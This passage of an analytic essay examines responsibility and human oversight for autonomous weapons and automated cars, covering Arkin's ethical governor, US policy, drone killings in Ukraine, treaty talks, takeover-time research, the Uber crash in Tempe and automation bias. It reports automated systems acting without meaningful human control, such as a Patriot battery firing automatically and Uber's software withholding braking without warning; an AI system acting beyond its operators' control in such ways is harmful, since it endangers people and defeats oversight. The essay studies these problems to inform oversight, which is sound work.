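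Sparrow answers this by comparing the machines to child soldiers. A twelve-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that a commander does not control, yet does not fully understand them and is not a fit person to punish, so the two conditions can occur together. But the example also weakens his argument, because nobody thinks that a commander who sends children into battle is blameless. Recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime under international law. Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of using the children but not of each killing they commit. That distinction is real, but it leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility than the one he describes.

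The same reply works for machines. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 200 strikes, and a commander sends out 50 of them for one strike each. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). If she knows this, she is responsible for taking the risk, even though she cannot know which drone will attack the wrong target. If nobody has tested the drones, she is reckless to use them. If thorough tests under realistic conditions found no such errors, a wrongful attack is closer to an accident, which Sparrow allows for. In each case, people can judge her decision to deploy the drones.

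The remaining part of Sparrow's objection is that recklessness is less serious than murder. Bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender is among the worst things an army can do, and if a machine does it, perhaps nobody is guilty of anything worse than recklessness.

Other replies spread the responsibility or assign it beforehand. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among many people, so there is no need to find a single culprit. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could volunteer to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The officer's consent answers the worry that blaming them would be unfair. The proposal helps the victim's family less, because they would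 know whom to blame but might never learn why the machine attacked.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, questions the claim that there is nobody to punish. But even if punishing a robot made sense, it would not give a commander any reason to be careful with the next robot.

### Dignity and the duty to judge each case

Other objections would remain even if someone accepted full responsibility for every death. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the laws of war require someone to consider, before each attack, whether the target is lawful, whether the attack is necessary and whether it would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. He thinks only people can make these judgments and that they cannot legitimately delegate the decision to kill. He compares this to due process in court. Even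 a program that always reached the correct verdict would not give the defendant a hearing before someone who could understand their case.

Human Rights Watch also argues that killing by machine violates human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to lose one, and so treats its victim as an object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software.

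Ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a wood at night never sees the soldiers in it. If dignity requires individual judgment, much of modern warfare violates it. Asaro's supporters can reply that somebody at least decided to attack that wood on that night, knowing roughly who was there. That reply makes the dignity objection strongest against weapons that roam widely for a long time, and weak against a drone that strikes a minute after someone sends it to a particular trench.

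Dignity may also conflict with saving lives. Suppose that soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake in an operation and that machines would kill five. Anyone who rejects the machines on grounds of dignity accepts five more deaths so that a person makes every decision. Some opponents would accept those deaths, but the five civilians might not. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) took the argument that machines could save lives more seriously than he had in 2007. He accepts that there is an ethical case for letting machines choose targets, at least in specific settings, and asks whether doing so fails to respect the people they kill.

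### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks machines could eventually respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. People in combat are frightened and tired, and sometimes they want revenge for a dead friend.

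Arkin thinks a robot's greatest advantage is that it doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man holding something long and thin may have to risk either shooting a farmer or being shot by a fighter. A robot can wait or move closer for a better look, and if the man turns out to be a fighter and shoots, the army loses a machine rather than a soldier. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to avoid the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations, which he blames for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

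In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He gave permission to fire, and his men shot at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still wants a person to make the decision. Immediately after the shooting, he told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which is the kind of accountability Sparrow fears losing.

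Arkin described his own design in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). Its central part is an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the weapon, and it can block an attack but does not propose one. Simplified, it works like this:

1. Before the mission, an operator reviews the targets and rules and explicitly accepts responsibility for the robot's use.
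2. During the mission, the robot's ordinary software proposes an attack.
3. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions based on the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It then checks that the robot's orders actually call for an attack on this target. If none of them does, the governor blocks the attack.
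5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would destroy the target with as little harm to civilians as possible. The limit on that harm depends on the target's military importance. If no combination stays within the limit, the robot holds fire.

The robot can therefore fire only if

*no prohibition forbids the attack + at least one order requires it + expected civilian harm is within the limit*

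A separate component compares the damage after each attack with what the robot had predicted. If the damage was greater, a number that Arkin calls "guilt" goes up, and when it passes a threshold the robot loses the use of some or all of its weapons. The number never goes down during a mission, so the robot can't undo the restriction. An operator can overrule a refusal to fire, but has to take responsibility explicitly.

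Arkin and his colleagues tried a prototype of the governor in simulation. One scenario came from a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which US forces used a drone to watch a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral but held fire because their rules forbade attacks on cemeteries. The governor also blocked the attack. This shows that software can apply a rule, but it doesn't test moral judgment, because somebody had already entered the cemetery's location and the fact that the people in it were fighters.

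That is the governor's main assumption. It checks an attack against the facts it receives, and the hardest fact to establish is who is a fighter. In one of Ramos's examples, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The law also protects fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so the robot has to recognise them too.

Small error rates can have large effects. Suppose a town has 980 civilians and 20 fighters, and the robot's recognition software correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters but also flags 2 per cent of the civilians. It would flag 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. Even if the governor applied every rule perfectly, about half of the people the robot shot would be civilians.

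Arkin reasonably answers that because the robot can take risks, its designers can set a stricter standard. If the software flagged only 60 per cent of the fighters but only one civilian in a thousand, it would flag 12 fighters and about one civilian. Soldiers who fear for their lives cannot be so patient. But this answer works best when the robot is alone. If it is guarding a platoon, holding fire puts the platoon at risk, so a commander may choose a looser standard. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can also hide from it or make civilians look like fighters.

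Arkin expects progress on recognition to take a long time. He proposes using such robots only for narrow missions at first, and he has supported a moratorium until they can comply with the laws of war as well as soldiers do. He and Asaro disagree partly about what would count as success. If robots with governors killed fewer civilians in fair tests, Arkin would want armies to use them, whereas Asaro would say that nobody had judged the individual cases. People do decide what the governor forbids and how much civilian harm it allows for each kind of target, but they decide before the mission. Philosophers such as Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning. If they are right, the governor will sometimes permit an attack that any decent soldier would refuse.

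### Why defensive weapons are an exception

Few opponents want to ban every weapon that fires by itself. They usually make an exception for systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980. Once the crew switch it to automatic, it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without approval, though a sailor can stop it. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1,500 metres in five seconds, so having a sailor approve each burst would use up much of the time available for shooting.

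The need for speed alone does not explain this exception. Guards at a checkpoint may also have five seconds to react when a group of people runs towards them, and hardly anyone thinks this justifies an automatic gun that shoots at people. Shooting a missile by mistake destroys a piece of metal, while shooting a person by mistake kills someone who may have been running away from something else.

American rules also distinguish between weapons that target equipment and weapons that target people. The 2012 directive's exception for defending bases and vehicles did not cover weapons that select people. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision exempts some supervised defensive systems from a senior-level review if they fire at equipment and not at people. Speed still matters because it is the reason nobody should have to approve each shot. When a weapon spends an hour looking for an empty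 radar station, a person has time to approve the strike, even though the target is also an object.

The exception holds only if the weapon can tell unoccupied objects from people and from objects with people inside. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after classifying them as threats. Few civilians travel close to a warship at sea, so identifying targets is easier for Phalanx than for a similar gun beside a city airport. Ramos similarly thinks that autonomous weapons in general may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-organised airspace, but not in close combat on the ground.

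### American policy

The United States has had a formal policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level suits every weapon. Phalanx and a drone that hunts people do need different kinds of supervision, but the wording also lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate for each weapon it wants to build.

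CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, contrary to what many people think. The phrase does not even appear in it. The directive's main safeguard is a demanding review by senior officials before anyone develops or fields such a weapon.

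The revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the approval process and a working group to help officials follow it, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some extra design constraints and review requirements, but criticised the Pentagon for keeping waivers and leaving important terms ambiguous.

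The January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, although the 90 days that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed for an update ended in early September. Commanders remain accountable under the memorandum for protecting civil liberties at every level, but this does not settle when a machine may kill. The new targeting doctrine does not settle it either. According to NDTV, the doctrine recognises that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none.

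Congress may write the existing standard into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill for 2027 that would require both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A future defence secretary would find a law harder to change than a directive, but this one would keep the flexible word "appropriate".

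The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials on 30 September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work two months after that order. The command does not exist yet, and its planned four-star commander would need the Senate's approval.

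### Reported killings in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine in 2026 suggest that autonomous weapons have already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) summarises two cases from earlier press reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article in favour of a treaty.

In the first, about two years earlier, ten Ukrainian drones flew into a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that his side expected everything in the selected area to die. He is the only source for the claim that no person chose the targets, and he has a commercial interest in it. If it is true, these were probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. A United Nations report had described the use of such a weapon in Libya in 2020, but did not establish that it killed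 anyone while acting by itself.

The second case has better evidence. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people taking shelter. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

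Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not the victims. He thinks the question will be hard to answer under existing law. International criminal law generally requires intent, and when a drone flies without a radio link, nobody may be able to find out afterwards what it detected. He wants states to accept enforceable duties and the companies that build such weapons to accept liability.

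He is right about the difficulty of proof, but neither case is a clear example of Sparrow's gap. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, somebody chose the field expecting everyone in it to die, and is responsible for the deaths much as an artillery officer would be. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody sent an experimental drone to blow up fuel tanks where civilians were likely to be. They may not have intended to kill those three people, but they could have foreseen the danger. A court might convict no one because the evidence is missing or the law requires intent, even though people could fairly be blamed.

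The Zaporizhzhia case also shows the limits of a rule that only forbids machines from targeting people. The drone was looking for fuel tanks, and the civilians died because it hit something else on the way.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

A week after that article appeared, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The convention restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

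Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and Anews report what the main participants wanted:

| Participant | Aim |
|---|---|
| A clear majority of states at the conference | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| About a dozen of them | Finish it within a year |
| Russia | No commitment to "negotiate" and no mention of "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| United States | A weaker text without a commitment to binding rules, on Løvold's account |
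| UN Secretary-General | A binding treaty by the end of 2026 |
| ICRC | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest |

The majority made concessions through the last night to try to win over Russia and the United States. It replaced "protocol" with an "instrument" that would have binding and non-binding elements, and by 3:30 a.m. on 21 November it had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate". Løvold reports that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. He gives much less detail about what the American delegates proposed, so his claim that both countries blocked the treaty is better supported for Russia than for the United States.

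The states finally agreed that a group of government experts should develop an instrument by consensus over the next two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold thinks the result gives Russia and the United States a veto, and that states that want binding rules will have to make them elsewhere.

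Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, after talks within it had produced too little. Russia and the United States joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence manufacturers and other armies, but it would not bind two of the countries most able to build such weapons.

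The content of a treaty would matter as much as its legal force. The ICRC's proposals would prohibit drones like those near Bakhmut if they did select soldiers by themselves. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for fuel tanks, so the proposals would restrict it rather than prohibit it, unless it counted as unpredictable. Those restrictions could prevent a similar attack only if they kept such drones away from where civilians live.

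## Whether a human can take over within seconds

The ICRC's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons would require a human supervisor who can intervene in time or switch the weapon off. Rules for partly automated cars depend on a similar supervisor, who may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within seconds. Long before such cars existed, psychologists doubted that people could do this job.

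Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that engineers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are often difficult, such as dealing with a fault that nobody predicted. Automation also removes the routine work that used to prepare operators for these tasks. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act in a hurry cannot do this.

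Bainbridge writes that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect faults, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails, which FirstEnergy's operators were slow to do in the 2003 blackout. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

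Her advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised so often in a realistic simulator that they hardly need to think. If a failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, they should not build the process.

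### How long drivers take

Many researchers since Bainbridge have measured how quickly drivers take over from automated cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured the time from a warning, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

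Comparisons within the same studies show what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Having more time available | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| A sound instead of only a visual warning* | −1.41 s |

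*Based on five or fewer studies.*

Drivers take longer to resume control partly because they have time to spare. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast people can respond from how fast they choose to, since a driver who isn't rushed may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they could have acted.

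In other ways the averages are too optimistic. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and practice cut about a second from their times. Studies also left out drivers who never responded, the group that matters most for safety. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, warns that times on the road can differ substantially from those in a simulator.

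Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied the more ordinary case in which nothing is wrong but the car needs its driver back, for instance before it leaves a motorway. They put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them either to monitor the car or to read a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph. In that time, the car would have travelled between about 60 and 800 metres. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more.

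Eriksson and Stanton therefore told designers to plan for the whole range of drivers. They also advised against using the short warning times from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, for routine handovers. A driver rushed in this way may swerve or brake harshly, which makes sense to avoid a crash but creates unnecessary danger in a routine handover.

### Hands on the wheel and an understood situation

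A takeover time usually ends when the driver touches the controls, which may be before the driver knows what to do. Someone who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel in two seconds may not yet have seen the motorcycle in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the fastest responses in the literature were dangerous, with severe braking or steering. They found that warnings showing where the hazard is do not make drivers respond faster, but such warnings could still help drivers respond correctly.

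Researchers call knowledge of what is happening around the car *situation awareness*. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) treats it as separate from a driver's spare mental capacity and studies how each affects the takeover, using nine combinations of traffic and distracting tasks. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator to see whether information projected onto the windscreen helped them deal with *silent failures*, in which the automation misses a hazard and gives no warning. Their analysis suggests the displays improved takeovers largely when they improved drivers' situation awareness.

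Drivers may also be poor judges of their own control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a simulated country road. On every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit them unless the driver intervened. In one arrangement, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over completely. Drivers reacted faster when they shared the wheel.

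After each run, the drivers rated how much control they had felt. Slower reactions went with higher ratings, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, and that making a larger correction feels more like being in charge. Complacency is another possible explanation, since people who feel in control may pay less attention. But drivers both felt more in control and reacted faster when sharing the wheel, which is evidence against complacency.

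They call the results preliminary. The drivers were mostly young, could not use the brakes and knew that the automation might cause a collision. Even so, a manufacturer should not treat drivers' confidence as evidence that they can intervene in time. If the ratings are misleading among people who expect a failure, they may be more misleading among people who have stopped expecting one.

### The crash in Tempe

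On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

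| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle; speed 44 mph | looking down |
| 5.2 | reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | switches between "vehicle" and "other" | looking down |
| 2.6 | classifies her as a bicycle | looking down |
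| 1.5 | detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | looking down |
| 1.2 | recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes | looking down |
| 1 | still holding back the brakes | looks up |
| 0.2 | sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | hands over control; speed 39 mph | turns the wheel |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

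The software had more than five seconds to respond but never correctly predicted Herzberg's path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had programmed the car to delay emergency braking because they worried that it would brake hard for dangers that did not exist. Whenever the car needed to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its braking very abruptly, the software waited one second while it checked the danger and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take control during that second, but the software gave no warning that the wait had begun. If the car could still avoid a crash afterwards, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise,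 it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash.

This was a poor choice, because if the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39, with about a fifth of the kinetic energy. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off to stop the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With its system switched on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed perfect sensors, so the true figures might be less impressive. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber also told investigators its revised software would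 have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the crash, less than a third of the shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies. But a driver watching the road would not have needed the alarm. At about 45 mph, someone who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped in about 59 metres, a distance the car covered in three seconds. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much further than the dark dashcam video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact.

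Vasquez had spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the console, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme. Earlier that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of the remaining one.

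### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, a prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she was the only person to face criminal charges over Herzberg's death. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called this kind of outcome a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the company that built it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.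 Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although a valve had stuck open and a light on the control panel wrongly indicated that it was closed.

Vasquez only partly fits the description of a crumple zone. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, which was her job, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. Holding only her criminally responsible is harder to justify, because Uber's managers had months to foresee that a person alone in the car would lose concentration, and its engineers chose to rely on her during a second in which the car gave her no warning. Companies can sometimes gain from a crumple zone, because making a supervisor legally responsible for every crash may cost less than building a car that can handle emergencies itself.

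Elish expects somebody to be blamed unfairly, whereas Sparrow worries that nobody can be held responsible. Adding a human supervisor may formally assign responsibility but create a "moral crumple zone", in which the supervisor is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Lost vigilance and automation bias

Experiments on boredom and attention began with radar operators in the Second World War. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each later half hour. Bainbridge's "impossible" looks too strong, because Mackworth's participants still caught most of the jumps after two hours. But a supervisor who misses one pedestrian in four can't be relied on as the main protection against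 fatal collisions. The jumps were also far more frequent than emergencies on a test route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times.

Automation bias, unlike a lapse in vigilance, also affects people who are still looking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for this bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, usually correctly. When the computer failed to report a problem, these participants missed it more often than people who worked without the computer. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted other instruments they knew to be completely reliable.

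Expertise helps people catch a machine's mistakes, but not enough. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80 per cent of assessments were correct. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20 per cent for inexperienced radiologists and about 46 per cent for very experienced ones. The radiologists were reading still images, not reacting to an approaching hazard, so more time alone would not solve the problem.

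In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military-style task: identifying aircraft, sometimes with advice from a computer. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew least slightly distrusted it. A short training course could therefore make operators worse at overseeing a machine if it taught them what the machine can do but not how it fails.

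Relying on a machine is often sensible. If it classifies 98 per cent of aircraft correctly and an unaided person 90 per cent, someone who always agrees with it will make a fifth as many mistakes as someone who ignores it. But a supervisor is useful only if they can recognise the 2 per cent of cases in which the machine is wrong, and for that they need some information that the machine lacks or has misread.

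### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which launch missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to base on 23 March, whose two crew were killed by a battery in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and it did not receive the signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. According to the British inquiry, the computer's rules for recognising such missiles were much broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

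Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, reports that the officer in charge ordered the launchers readied but did not mean to fire yet. The system was set to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The operators thought it needed their approval to fire (a human "in the loop") and learned too late that it would fire unless they stopped it (a human "on the loop").

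The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, far longer than any driver gets, and still approved the computer's mistake. They could not see the aircraft, and their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had few ways to check what the screen showed. Taking longer to decide would still have helped, but mainly by giving the computer more data.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was a military jet descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the possible threat, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

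The American investigation attributed the misreading largely to stress and an expectation of attack, which led the crew to interpret the data to fit what they already believed. The large display in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's altitude, so he depended on what his crew told him. The case supports Arkin's confidence in machines on the narrow point of reading an altitude, which a computer had done correctly. But the Patriot's computer misidentified the aircraft, and identification matters more than altitude. In both cases, a second, independent source of information about the aircraft that was easy to read would have helped more than a few extra seconds.

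### What the law asks of drivers

UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve cars that drive themselves on motorways, gives drivers time to take over because they cannot do so immediately. It came into force in 2021 for speeds of up to 60 km/h, and governments later extended it to 130 km/h. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, or at once if there is a severe fault.

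At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so it has to detect hazards from far away. Many hazards appear with less warning. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself instead of waiting for the driver. This follows Bainbridge's advice on very fast failures. It is almost the reverse of Uber's design, which relied on the human to handle emergencies while the machine did the easier driving.

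The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake, using signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. These checks would catch a sleeping driver, but they do not show whether the driver understands the traffic, since a person watching a film can blink and move their head normally.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on who is to blame. It creates the legal role of *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving while an approved self-driving feature is on. This person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives during that time. The company behind the feature answers to a regulator, which can fine it or withdraw its approval. The user-in-charge must remain able to respond to a transition demand, which is the car's request that they take over. They keep their immunity until the transition period ends, then legally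 become the driver again even if they have not taken control.

The Act requires approved cars to give the user enough time to prepare to take over, but it does not set a number of seconds. The cars must also keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a user who fails to respond. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

This removes much of the moral crumple zone, because drivers no longer take the blame for a car they were allowed not to watch. Some of it remains when the driver takes over. A driver who takes control in the last second of the transition period may be in a lane and at a speed they did not choose, with a lorry alongside, and a court would have to decide how much they should have noticed. The Act gives no immunity to drivers of ordinary cars with steering assistance, who must watch the road throughout. Bainbridge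 thought people were worst at this kind of monitoring, but the law treats these drivers as though they were driving normally.

### Which time budgets allow a takeover

An average takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not make a three-second time budget safe, since many people will take longer than average. The proportion depends on how widely their times vary. Reaction times typically have a long tail of slow responses, which engineers often describe with a log-normal distribution:

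*share too late = 1 − Φ(ln(time budget ÷ median time) ÷ spread)*

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds and the spread is 0.5, the average takeover time is about 2.8 seconds, close to the average in the 129 studies.

| Time budget | Drivers who take over too late |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 50% |
| 5 s | 8% |
| 7 s | 2% |
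| 10 s | 0.3% |

The drivers in the table are invented, and the calculation leaves out anyone who is asleep or never responds. Zhang and colleagues caution that their data cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes come from exactly these extreme cases. But the table shows why a car that gives ten seconds' warning must still be able to stop safely without the driver. If cars across a country issued 100,000 transition demands a day, about 280 drivers would miss the ten-second deadline.

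When there is less than about one second to respond, the machine has to act alone. A person already waiting for one particular signal can sometimes press a button that quickly, but they cannot judge whether pressing it is right. This applies to both the C-RAM operator's veto and the alarm in Tempe.

A driver who has between one and about three seconds to take over can do so if they are already watching the road and only have to brake, but not if they are reading or holding a phone. The practised responses Bainbridge describes may help pilots and other professionals act in that time, but few car owners will train in a simulator.

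With roughly three to seven seconds, many people will get their hands on the controls, but a distracted driver may still do the wrong thing. In one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, less than seven seconds was considered insufficient for a fully distracted driver, while in another, ten seconds was judged adequate. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation propose for lethal decisions falls within the three-to-seven-second range. It would give an operator time to stop an attack they already suspected was wrong, but rarely enough time to discover that the computer had misidentified a target.

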